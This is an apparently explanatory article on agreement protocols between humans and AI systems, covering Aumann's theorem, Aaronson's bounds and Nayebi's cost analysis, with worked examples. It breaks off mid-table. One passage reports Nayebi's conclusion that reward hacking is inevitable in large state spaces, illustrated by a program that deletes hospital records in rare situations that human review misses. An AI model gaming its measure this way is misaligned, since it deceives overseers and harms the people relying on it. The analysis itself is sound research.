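# Unequal costs of judging and interacting in agreement between humans and AI systems

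## What is an agreement protocol, and what does it cost each party?

An agreement protocol is a rule for exchanging messages until the parties' estimates of some quantity are close. Economists began to analyse such exchanges in the 1970s and 1980s as a model of how rational people come to share an opinion. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have since used the model to ask how much people and AI systems must tell each other before they judge the same behaviour alike. Protocols are usually measured by the number of messages they need, which doesn't show who sends the messages or how much work each one takes.

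Suppose a person and an AI system must agree on how likely it is that a new program is safe to release. The person takes half an hour to judge one version of the program, and the AI system takes one second. If each has to judge a hundred versions, the AI system finishes in under two minutes and the person works for fifty hours.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) describes training on human and AI feedback as an agreement protocol. This example is close to how developers train language models today. The parties are human raters and AI agents, the situations they judge are prompts or records of what a system did, and the messages are short verdicts: a preference between two answers, a rating on a scale, or a safety flag. On this reading, a party has to evaluate something before sending almost every message, so almost every message includes the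 cost of an evaluation.

### Three costs and two directions

Evaluation cost is the time or money one party spends to judge one output or state. In the example, it is 1,800 seconds for the person and one second for the AI system.

Sampling cost is the time or money one party spends to draw one example from its own or another party's beliefs, to predict what that party would say. To predict how the person will rate a program, the AI system needs examples of her ratings, real or simulated. Each real rating takes half an hour, and simulated ratings are only as good as the simulation. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) assumes that nobody can model the human's predictions well, since otherwise a model could take the human's place. Its analysis uses only the single answers that the human actually gives.

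Interaction cost is the cost to a party of producing, reading and answering messages, including any sampling this requires. Nayebi treats evaluation and sampling as two subroutines and gives each separate running times for humans and AI agents, reasoning that asking a human a question typically costs more. A cost asymmetry is a large difference between parties in evaluation or interaction cost.

Cost is different from accuracy. The person may reach a better or worse verdict in half an hour than the AI system does in a second, and a faster chip would cut the AI system's cost without correcting any of its mistakes. Cost is also different from private information. The person may know that the program will run in a hospital, which cost her nothing to learn and which the AI system doesn't know. Two parties can have identical costs but different information, as when each tosses the same coin once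 and keeps the result private.

The asymmetry can run in two directions, which call for different remedies. In the program example, the human's judgement costs more, so a good protocol would ask for it rarely. But a person who could not have found a certain bug in a week may need only a minute to confirm it once somebody points to the faulty line. In that case the judge, the party that decides whether to accept an output or argument, has much less to do than the prover, the party that does the work and argues for its result. Debate between AI systems before a human judge tries to exploit this difference. Both asymmetries can hold at once, because checking may take far less effort than the prover's search even though a minute of the person's time costs far more than a minute of computing.

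### Priors, partitions and Aumann's theorem

The theory of agreement starts with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The paper models two people who begin with the same beliefs, learn different things and then compare opinions.

His model has a state space, a set of D possible situations called states, one of which is the true one. Before receiving private information, all parties hold the same probability distribution over the states, called the common prior. Each party also has a knowledge partition, which divides the state space into cells. The party learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. The party's posterior for an event is the probability it assigns to the event after learning the cell. It equals the share of the cell's prior probability that belongs to the event.

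The remaining concept is common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, people have common knowledge of an event they watch together in sight of each other. Aumann also gives a definition in terms of partitions, which is easier to compute with. It builds a set of states, starting with every state in the same cell of Alice's partition as the true state. It then adds every state that shares a cell of Bob's partition with any state already in the set, does the same with Alice's partition, and keeps alternating until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in the resulting set.

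Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. To prove it, call the set just constructed P. It is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Then the event has probability *a* within each of Alice's cells in P, and therefore within P as a whole. The same reasoning over Bob's cells gives *b*. The event has only one probability within P, so *a* = *b*. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

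*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) sets out several assumptions that the theorem's proof uses but its one-sentence statement omits. For instance, it must be common knowledge between the parties which prior they share and that each of them updates on it by the standard rule of conditional probability. The common prior is itself open to doubt, since Aumann observed that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree heartily, and he allowed that this might count against the idea. He did not think it settled the matter, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes some newer protocols that replace the common prior with a calibration condition, which requires roughly that things to which a party gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per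 cent of the time.

### Four states, four announcements

The theorem concerns people whose posteriors are already common knowledge, and does not cover how they become common knowledge. The obvious way is for people to talk, and a small example shows what happens when they do.

There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. The event is {1, 4}. Alice's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The true state is 1. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives the event a probability of 1/3.

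Aumann used this set-up to show why common knowledge matters. Before anybody speaks, Alice can work out that Bob's posterior is 1/3, since it is 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible. Bob can work out that Alice's is 1/2. So each knows the other's opinion, and they still disagree. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his posterior, because he thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 she couldn't tell whether it was 1/3 or 1.

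Now let them announce their posteriors in turn, starting with Alice.

| Message | Speaker | Announcement | State it rules out | States left for an onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1/2 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Bob | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Alice | 1/2 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/2 | none | 1, 2 |

Alice's opening 1/2 carries no information, because she would have given the same number in any of the four states. Bob would have announced 1 in state 4, so an onlooker can rule out that state when he announces 1/3. Alice had already ruled it out, but Bob's message lets him learn more from her next one. If the true state had been 3, Alice would have been unable to tell 3 from 4 until she heard his 1/3, and her posterior would then have dropped to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, which rules out state 3. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2, and his final announcement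 only confirms this.

Alice said the same thing twice, and Bob learned something only the second time. Such repetition can last much longer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that with a common prior and finite partitions, the parties always agree after finitely many steps. They also showed that for any number *n* there is a case in which the parties repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*, so an observer would think they were deadlocked until the last step.

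Suppose Alice is a person who needs ten minutes per message, including the time to read the previous one and work out what it implies, and Bob is an AI system that needs one second. Over the four messages, Alice spends 20 minutes and Bob spends 2 seconds, so Alice accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total time even though each sends two messages. If Bob opens instead, his 1/3 eliminates state 4, Alice's 1/2 eliminates state 3, and Bob's 1/2 closes the exchange. This takes three messages instead of four, and it halves Alice's time because she no longer sends her uninformative first message.

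### What agreement is worth

At the end of the exchange, both parties assign the event a probability of 1/2, although in state 1 the event has occurred. Further talk would not help, because neither party's partition separates state 1 from state 2. In this example, Alice and Bob reached the same probability through announcements as they would have by sharing all their information.

That does not always happen. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two numbers match. Whatever they roll, each says 1/6. They agree at once, with common knowledge, and could repeat 1/6 forever without learning anything more. If Alice said "I rolled a 6", Bob would know for certain whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases have probability zero.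 In the dice example, if each face has even a slightly different chance of coming up, Alice's posterior depends on her roll, so announcing it reveals the roll. But this works only if Bob can tell 16.6 per cent from 16.7 per cent and knows what the difference means. People can seldom do either, so the proof offers little reassurance in practice.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) considers cases such as a physician and a diagnostic model that hold different evidence about one patient and must settle on a treatment. It constructs games in which the two parties agree on the best action before communicating and still do badly. If a perfect decision takes a conversation of *c* bits, the action they initially agree on has a utility of at most 2 to the power −*c*/2. For ten bits that is 1/32, on a scale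 whose maximum is 1. A protocol that ends early may therefore take little effort from either party because they haven't shared their useful information. The effort an agreement takes means little without some account of what the agreement contains.

### How many messages agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that the conversation ends, but not how soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that it might last extremely long, and that this was why honest, rational people still disagree in real life. In his 2005 paper *The Complexity of Agreement*, he reported that his suspicion was wrong.

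He considers parties who estimate an objective, a function that scores each possible state from 0 to 1 and whose expected value they must agree on. An event is the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1. He also relaxes the target from exact agreement to agreement within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Under the protocol of the four-state example, in which the parties take turns to announce their current expectation, two parties with a common prior reach this target after at most

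1/(δε²)

messages. The size of the state space does not appear in the formula. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, whether the parties are arguing over four states or over more states than there are atoms. To agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000. For comparison, two parties who must jointly compute a typical function of their private data, even to within 1/10, need to exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to the data. Agreeing with each other is much easier than getting the answer right.

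The proof tracks the average, over all states, of the square of a party's estimate. After Alice announces her estimate, Bob knows everything her number conveys as well as what he knew before. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as the estimates are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, this average squared gap is more than δε², so each message raises the tracked quantity by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the quantity cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases. In the four-state example, the quantity is 1/4 for Alice at the start, 1/3 for Bob after her first message, 3/8 for Alice after his reply, and still 3/8 for Bob after her second message, when the gap is zero and they agree.

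Bayesian agents in these conversations change their estimates by more than people usually do. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and that Alice then says 90 per cent. In the model, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, perhaps 85 or 95 depending on what else he knows, whereas a person in her place might hope to move him only to 10 or 15. The bound is so small because of large jumps like these.

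A single message could carry a lot of information if it were a number with many decimals, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. Each party compares its estimate with the estimate of an imaginary onlooker who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information, then reports only "high", "low" or "medium". The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though the constant in the proof is far larger.

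The result extends to N parties who can send messages only along certain links, as in an organisation where not everyone talks to everyone. Let *d* be the diameter of this network, the largest number of links that a message must cross between any two parties. Estimates travel outward from one party to all the others and then back, over and over. After a number of messages of order

Nd²/(δε²)

every pair agrees within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If all pairs are to agree at the same time with that probability, each pair must meet the stricter tolerance δ/N², which multiplies the bound by N². The state space is again absent.

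These bounds come with two conditions. First, the probability 1 − δ is measured under the parties' shared prior, so they have good reason to expect agreement, but they have no guarantee if the true situation is one that this prior treats as nearly impossible. Second, the agreement need only hold at some step. Aaronson notes that in perverse cases, parties may nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently. Bedaywi and colleagues study the stricter requirement that the agreed action never change again. They find games in which a fixed number of bits would be enough for a good decision, but lasting agreement takes a number of rounds at least proportional to the number of possible observations.

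### What the message count leaves out

Aaronson's protocol can require an enormous amount of computation even when the conversation is short. Each announcement is an average over all states that remain possible, and a party identifies those states by working out what the other would have said in each one. With four states, this takes about a minute on paper. If forty yes-or-no properties describe a program, there are about 1.1 trillion states, and an AI system that evaluates one per second would need some 35,000 years to go through them once, although the bound is still 64 messages. Aaronson acknowledges this, and he and Robin Hanson before him studied bounded agents, parties with limited computation, to see how much of the theory still holds.

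The work is difficult as well as long, because an estimate alone gives little information about the evidence behind it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is and estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who has seen a single toss, a head, will say 2/3, and so will someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If both know that each saw one toss, and they announce 2/3 and 1/3, they can deduce that there was one head and one tail and settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they have to consider every possibility, announce new estimates, and repeat the process. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* describes how a person experiences this. The listener learns that the other person's confidence is now 70 per cent, which implies something about what she saw, but has no idea what. People in that position usually resort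 to sharing the evidence itself or splitting the difference. Aumann's guarantee does not apply to splitting the difference, which is a form of haggling.

A record of the conversation also doesn't reveal whether anyone did the thinking. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that a third party who sees only a finite sequence of alternating opinions can never rule out that it belongs to a proper Bayesian exchange. Two parties who pick numbers idly can therefore leave the same transcript as two who reason flawlessly, with far less effort.

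Even if we ignore the thinking inside each message, a message count treats all messages as equal, whoever sends them. In a two-party exchange with strict turns, each side sends half. If a message takes Alice ten minutes and Bob one second, the 64 messages of the earlier example take 5 hours and 20 minutes of her time and 32 seconds of his. The 1,000 messages for a margin of 0.1 take more than 83 hours of her time and about 8 minutes of his. These are upper limits, and many conversations will end sooner. Making Bob a thousand times faster would not reduce Alice's time, but a protocol that halved the number of her messages and doubled the number of his would cut the total time roughly in half, even though the count would rise from 64 to 80.

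With more parties, the human's place in the network also matters. Suppose ten AI systems and one person are connected so that one party is at the centre and the other ten are linked only to it. One full cycle of Aaronson's protocol, outward from the centre and back, takes 20 messages. If the person is at the centre, she sends ten of them and spends 100 minutes, whereas at the edge she sends one and spends ten minutes. Both arrangements have the same N and *d*, and therefore the same bound.

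Longer messages can sometimes drastically reduce the number of messages needed. Aaronson constructs an objective on which turn-taking needs almost 1/ε² messages, while a different protocol needs only one from each party. Each party sends a batch of bits at once and adds increasing random noise to the later ones, because an abrupt stop would leave the parties in disagreement. He shows this only for specially built cases. How much time it would save Alice depends on how she spends her ten minutes. If she spends them recalling where the conversation stood each time Bob answers, sending a single long message saves nearly all of that time. If she spends them on evaluations, she saves only the time for those that the shorter exchange no longer needs.

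## What happens to agreement when human judgements are the expensive ones?

Aaronson's bounds on the number of messages hold for parties who share a prior, discuss one objective and compute every message instantly. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) analysed agreement between humans and AI agents under much weaker assumptions, asking how long coordination takes and when the computation is feasible. The formulas in the paper's final version, published at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, show how the total time changes when human judgements are slow.

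### Many objectives and no common prior

Nayebi calls the goal ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement. M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and N is the number of parties, including both humans and AI agents. Each objective has its own state space, and D is the size of the largest one. The parties broadcast numbers between 0 and 1, and each party uses the numbers it receives to split the cells of its knowledge partition into smaller ones. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of parties, the pair's expected values are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. Ten parties form 45 pairs, so five objectives give 225 conditions.

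Each party starts with its own prior. Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state, and calls the sum the prior distance, ν. If Alice gives three states the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Bob gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 when the priors are the same.

The protocol has two stages for each objective. The parties first announce expected values until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, meaning that they could all have reached their present beliefs from a single distribution. They then proceed as if they had started from that distribution, using Aaronson's protocol to bring their estimates together.

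The first stage can be long. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so N parties can make fewer than ND splits in total. Nayebi argues that at least one split happens every N messages or so while the parties disagree, which limits the stage to about N²D messages. In the worst case, they talk until everyone knows the true state, when their priors no longer matter.

The weak point of this argument is the claim that disagreement always leads to a split. The claim is plausible with a common prior, because then only private information can make the parties differ. But suppose neither party can tell two states apart, and Alice gives the first a probability of 0.7 while Bob gives it 0.3. Each would announce the same number in either state, so their messages would split no cells and they would go on disagreeing. Nayebi's proof of this step does not cover this case. The result seems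 to need the further condition that the parties' messages keep revealing something about the state for as long as they disagree.

### How much the parties must say

Nayebi's upper bound for parties with unlimited computing power is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term is the search for a common prior, repeated for each objective. The second is Aaronson's bound for N parties, adapted to the worst possible network, a ring in which messages may have to pass through nearly everyone. It is looser than it has to be. Aaronson's bound contains δ where Nayebi's version of it contains δ², and with the original form the second term would come to M²N⁵/(ε²δ). The same order of messages is enough if the parties say only "high", "medium" or "low".

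For one person, one AI system and one objective, the main change from Aaronson's result is that the bound again depends on D, the number of states. The program with forty yes-or-no properties has about 1.1 trillion states. If both tolerances are 0.1, 1,000 messages are enough with a common prior. Without one, the first term of the bound alone is 4.4 trillion messages, ignoring constants. If the person sends half of these and spends a minute on each, she needs about four million years. This is an upper bound, and parties with nearly the same priors may finish much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

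There is also a floor. Nayebi proves that for some objectives, state spaces and priors, every protocol has to exchange at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, however much computing power the parties have. The formula is easier to remember with a rough reading in mind: it takes about log(1/ε) bits to state a number to within ε, and there is one such number for each objective and each pair of parties. With five objectives, ten parties and a margin of 0.01, it comes to about 3,300 bits, again ignoring constants. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it.

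Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" efficiently, since in the extreme there might be a separate objective for every state of the world. The parties should therefore agree on a short list of objectives. The dependence on the number of parties, N, is less worrying in practice if the AI agents only have to agree with one human and not with each other. With ten parties, nine pairs then have to agree instead of 45.

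Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which no single bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor and the parties establish a common prior by solving a particular set of equations. This bound is of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), so it depends on D, unlike the general bound. Nayebi considers gradual updating realistic because people and machines with limited computing power rarely revise their beliefs completely after one message. When the priors coincide, ν is 0 and the bound no longer depends on the size of the state space.

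All these bounds still leave out the cost of working out what to say.

### What a bounded agent has to do

Robin Hanson introduced the term "Bayesian wannabes" for bounded agents who can make sense of what they would conclude if they had enough computing power. He proved, under certain assumptions, that if two wannabes agree to disagree about an objective, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world, such as the result of a long calculation. Differences in private information therefore can't fully explain their dispute. But as Aaronson points out, this result does not give the wannabes a procedure for settling the dispute.

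Aaronson looked for such a procedure, and first had to exclude trivial ones. Two parties who ignore all their evidence and both say 1/3 agree before they exchange a message, but if one of them had said 2/3, they would never have agreed. So he required the parties to make a good-faith effort, and proposed a test for it. A referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and the transcript of the conversation, and tries to tell whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or wannabes imitating them. The imitation is good enough if the referee does hardly better than chance. Aaronson suggests allowing an advantage of at most 0.00001.

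To pass the test, each party needs one subroutine for evaluating states and another for sampling from its own beliefs or the other party's. Aaronson admits that the second is debatable, because it is odd for Alice to be able to sample from Bob's beliefs whenever she wants. He argues that people do something similar when they try to work out what someone else is thinking. Nayebi keeps both subroutines but has the parties sample from each other's priors.

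Sampling gives only approximate answers, which is a problem when messages depend on thresholds. Suppose Alice must say "high" if her expected value is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise, and the true figure is 0.5000001. She would need an enormous sample to find out which word to use, and a referee could catch her if she guessed. Aaronson's remedy is for everyone, including perfect Bayesians, to add a little random noise to each number before sending it. A small error in Alice's estimate then changes the probabilities of her possible messages only slightly. For a margin of 0.1, the noise never exceeds 0.0025, and the maximum number of messages at most doubles. The proof uses noise in which small deviations are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling off smoothly, and Aaronson could not make it work with noise spread evenly over a range. Tired human raters also add noise, but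 its distribution can't be chosen to suit the proof.

Alice must still take account of everything said so far, but the sampling subroutine does not condition on the conversation. Aaronson solves this with sampling trees, which the parties build before they start talking. Alice draws a number B of states that she considers possible. For each of these, she draws B states that Bob would consider possible if that state were the true one. For each of those, she draws B states that she herself would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message. When messages arrive, she gives more weight to the branches in which the sender would have been likely to send them, and averages the objective over the weighted tree.

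The number of samples grows very quickly with each level of the tree. In Nayebi's version, B must be at least 40/ε, which is 400 for a margin of 0.1. Three levels then require 64 million samples, and four require 25.6 billion. At a minute per sample, a person would take about 120 years to complete the three-level tree, before any messages were exchanged. In Aaronson's two-party setting with a common prior, the number of subroutine calls does not depend on how much each party knows, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). He calls the procedure "still not practical".

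Nayebi extends it to many parties and objectives with no common prior. The time to reach agreement is at most of order

M · T · (e^(N²D) + B^(9M²N⁷/(δ²ε²))),

where the exponent of the first term leaves out logarithmic factors, as Nayebi also does in a talk of June 2026, and δ in the second is the part of the permitted failure probability reserved for the second stage. T is the time that the parties need for one round of subroutine calls. The two terms in the brackets belong to the same two stages as before, but what used to be a number of messages is now an exponent, because every further message adds a level to the tree.

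Nayebi calculates a bound on the number of subroutine calls for two parties with a common prior and one objective, where ε and δ are both 1/2 and the referee's test is also lax, with a threshold of 1/2. The bound is about 10 to the power 10^13.28, a number with some 19 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. With the same ε and δ, Aaronson's bound for perfect Bayesians is eight messages. Nayebi's bound is so large almost entirely because the proof makes bounded agents imitate unbounded ones. It is only an upper bound, so it does not show that two people with such loose standards would find it hard to agree.

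### The price of one round

The term T contains everything the theorem has to offer on unequal costs. Let q of the N parties be human. Write sₕ and eₕ for the time a human needs to draw one sample and to evaluate one state, and sₐ and eₐ for the same two times for an AI agent. Then

T = q(sₕ + eₕ) + (N − q)(sₐ + eₐ).

Nayebi assumes that all the humans are equally fast, and likewise all the AI agents.

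With one person and one AI system, N = 2 and q = 1. If each human call takes 60 seconds and each AI call takes 0.1 seconds, one round takes 60 + 60 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 120.2 seconds. If the AI calls took no time, the round would take 120 seconds, which is less than 0.2 per cent shorter. If each human call took 30 seconds instead, the round would take 60.2 seconds, or about half as long.

| Change | T in seconds | Saving |
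|---|---|---|
| none | 120.2 | |
| AI calls free | 120.0 | 0.17% |
| human calls twice as fast | 60.2 | 49.9% |

The person's judgements therefore account for nearly all of T. With these numbers, the calls of 600 AI agents would take as long as those of one person. Adding ten more agents raises T by only two seconds, to 122.2. Adding them is still a bad idea, because N also appears in the exponents as N⁷, which grows from 128 to about 36 million.

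The figure of 0.1 seconds for an AI call assumes that the AI system samples the person's beliefs from a model of her. If it has to ask her each time, T rises to about 180 seconds, nearly all of which is her time. She also has to sample the AI system's beliefs, by imagining what it would say. Neither answering the system nor imagining its answers is a judgement about the program they are discussing.

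T multiplies the whole bound, and none of the quantities in the brackets depends on it, so the parties make the same number of calls whether a human call takes a second or a week. Unequal costs therefore change the total cost of the process but not whether it converges.

T matters little in the worst case, because halving a number with 19 trillion digits still leaves a number with 19 trillion digits. Making human judgement faster is worthwhile only if something else has already made the rest of the formula small, such as a short list of objectives and a state space with few cases that matter. The person's time then becomes the main constraint, and the theorem doesn't show how to reduce it.

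### A needle in twenty states

An upper bound can be large merely because the proof is wasteful. Nayebi therefore adds a lower bound for protocols that use sampling trees. For any such protocol, one can construct an objective and two parties whose priors differ by at least ν, and who still have to draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. The construction works like a needle in a haystack: the priors differ over something so improbable that random draws almost never hit it. Nayebi lets ν shrink exponentially as the state space grows, and the time needed is then at least of order

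M · T′ · e^D,

where T′ is the sampling part of T, qsₕ + (N − q)sₐ.

With D = 20 and constants ignored, e^D is about 490 million samples. In the example with one person and one AI system, T′ is 60.1 seconds, so the preparation takes more than 900 years. If AI calls took no time, the preparation would be about a year and a half shorter.

With only 20 states, though, the person could evaluate every one in 20 minutes. And if the two parties could write down their priors as lists of 20 numbers, they could swap the lists. The bound applies because Nayebi's parties have no such lists and can learn about a prior only by drawing from it. It is a limit on this kind of sampling, and other ways of finding the needle may take little effort.

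The needle also makes almost no difference to the expected value. A state with a probability of two in a billion can change an expected score by at most two billionths, so parties who want to agree to within 0.1 could ignore it. They would spend most of those 900 years establishing a common prior, which would bring their estimates hardly any closer.

Still, situations too rare to have much effect on an average are sometimes the ones that matter most. Suppose a program deletes a hospital's records in one situation out of a million. A person and an AI system can agree almost perfectly about the program's average behaviour without either having seen that situation. If the person examines one random situation a minute, she will see 60,000 in 1,000 hours and have about a 6 per cent chance of finding the dangerous one. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the chosen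 measure while doing something its designers did not want, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The paper recommends concentrating on the parts of the state space where failures would be serious, instead of trying to cover it uniformly, and having an adversary who is looking for failures choose the samples.

In those 1,000 hours, the AI system could draw 36 million situations at 0.1 seconds each, and would meet the dangerous one about 36 times on average. If it could recognise that something was odd, the person would need only a minute to judge the case. The sampling-tree protocol does not allow this division of labour, because both parties build their own trees.

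### Three meanings of "tolerate"

The paper includes a table that compares eight frameworks on ten properties. Only Nayebi's own framework has a tick in the column headed "Asym.", which records whether a framework "tolerates asymmetric evaluation or interaction costs". The other seven are Aumann's theorem, Aaronson's protocol, work by Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet on parties with almost common priors, and four approaches that later sections describe: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants while working with her; iterated amplification, in which a person uses AI assistants to answer questions too hard for her alone; debate; and tractable agreement, which replaces the common prior with calibration. The table below shows five of the ten columns.

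| Framework | No common prior needed | Several objectives | Bounded agents | Noisy messages | Asymmetric costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's theorem | no | no | no | no | no |
| Aaronson | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Almost common priors | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
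| Debate | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tractable agreement | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Nayebi | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the "Asymmetric costs" column, debate has a cross, although its purpose is to let a judge with little time rule on work that took far longer. The only tick is for a framework that makes everybody do the same work. These marks are surprising at first because "tolerate" can mean at least three things.

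Accounting for unequal costs can mean including them as variables in the analysis. Nayebi's analysis does this with separate symbols, sₕ, eₕ, sₐ and eₐ, for which anyone can substitute their own figures. This is useful, and it produced the 0.17 per cent above, but it is easy to do. Aaronson's procedure treats evaluation and sampling as black boxes and counts how often the parties call them. Multiplying Alice's calls by a minute and Bob's by a tenth of a second would give an account with unequal costs. Aaronson had no reason to do this, since he was not writing about people and machines.

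Tolerating unequal costs can also mean that the parties still reach agreement when their costs differ. Nayebi's theorem meets this standard, subject to the doubt about parties whose messages reveal nothing. Aaronson's simulation also meets it, under its own assumptions, because its number of calls doesn't depend on what a call costs either. Any protocol with a fixed limit on the number of calls will meet it, provided that each call takes a finite time. That includes a protocol that requires a person to make several billion calls, though she may not consider it tolerant of her costs.

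People who want to use a protocol will usually care about whether it moves work to the party who can do it more easily. If Bob works much faster than Alice, a protocol that halved her messages and doubled his would save time even though the total number of messages rose. In Nayebi's theorem, the person's share of the calls stays the same however fast the machines become, so the theorem does not accommodate asymmetric costs in this sense.

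However, the general lower bound does not rule out such a protocol, because it applies only to the total number of bits, not to which party sends them or how much effort they take to produce.

### Are some bits cheaper than others?

A commenter raised this point in an online discussion of the paper, using pretraining as the example. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text, most of it written by people. Suppose human values are large, complicated and fragile, but a model could work out almost all of them from this text if it knew what to look for. After pretraining, people would only have to supply a pointer to the right values among everything the model had learned. They would need to send few expensive messages, because the model would already have most of the bits.

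The paper's author replied that pretraining does not avoid the lower bound. On this view, a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and whoever constructs it must already have resolved the same ambiguity among objectives during pretraining. The bound therefore applies whether the information needed to resolve that ambiguity is acquired during pretraining or later.

The commenter accepted this but said that it missed the point. Developers measure training text in word fragments called tokens. Thirty trillion tokens amount to roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. In practice, some bits are much cheaper than others.

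Both are right, because one is about how many bits agreement requires and the other is about how hard those bits are to get. For ten parties and a margin of 0.01, the lower bound is about 660 bits per objective, ignoring constants, so even a million objectives would need only about 660 million bits. If people had to supply these through one-bit verdicts, at a minute per verdict, it would take more than 1,200 years of nonstop work. The pretraining text holds about 1.5 million times as many bits, and people have already written it for other reasons, so it takes no extra work from the person now overseeing the model. Meeting the bound is therefore impossible if every bit must come from a new verdict, but modest if the bits can come from existing text. This weakens the practical conclusion that a long list of values is hopeless, but it doesn't change the mathematics.

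A bit of information from text counts towards agreement only if it reduces uncertainty about the objectives in question, and most of the 10¹⁵ easily obtained bits concern spelling, football results and the like. The text also describes many value systems, held by people who disagreed with one another, but it doesn't identify which one a particular person wants an AI system to follow. She has to supply that information herself, which takes her a minute per bit.

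## Can a person reach agreement with an AI system without simulating it?

Aaronson's and Nayebi's bounded agents do most of their work before the conversation starts. They build sampling trees to simulate what the other party would say in situations that may never arise. People use weather forecasts without any model of the forecaster's beliefs, knowing only that it rains on about seven in ten of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a track record of this sort can replace the simulation, with the same limit on the number of messages that Aaronson found for perfect Bayesians.

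### Calibration inside a conversation

An outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability v that she predicts, the outcomes average v in the cases where she predicted v. Calibration is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who predicts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

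In the protocol, a person and an AI system work through a long series of cases. Suppose they review programs and estimate the chance that each will fail in its first month. The AI system has the test results, and the person knows how customers will use the program. For each program, the AI system makes a prediction, the person replies with hers, and they alternate until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both later learn whether the program failed.

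Conversation calibration is somewhat stricter than calibration. For every round and every pair of numbers v and v′, the average outcome must be v across all the cases in which a party predicted v in that round just after the other party predicted v′. The practical definition uses narrow ranges for the other party's predictions and allows small errors. This condition depends only on the two latest predictions, whereas a perfect Bayesian must be right on average given the entire conversation and all her private evidence, so she has to work out what every earlier message implied.

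If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the cases they come within ε of each other after at most

1/(ε²δ − β)

messages. The error term β shrinks towards zero as the cases accumulate, which leaves Aaronson's 1/(ε²δ). The parties need no common prior, or any prior at all, and an adversary may choose the cases.

For example, suppose the AI system's opening prediction is a 0.6 probability of failure for each of 100 programs, 60 of which will fail. The reviewer knows which ones will run on old hardware. She raises the prediction to 0.8 for 50 programs, of which 40 fail, and lowers it to 0.4 for the other 50, of which 20 fail. Her 0.8 makes the AI system's test results more informative, because a certain memory fault matters only on old hardware. The system now predicts 1.0 for 25 of those programs, all of which fail, and 0.6 for the other 25, of which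 15 fail. It has nothing to add about the 50 programs she lowered to 0.4, so it adopts her prediction for them.

| Message | Speaker | Predictions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI system | 0.6 for all 100 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Reviewer | 0.8 for 50, 0.4 for 50 | 0.20 |
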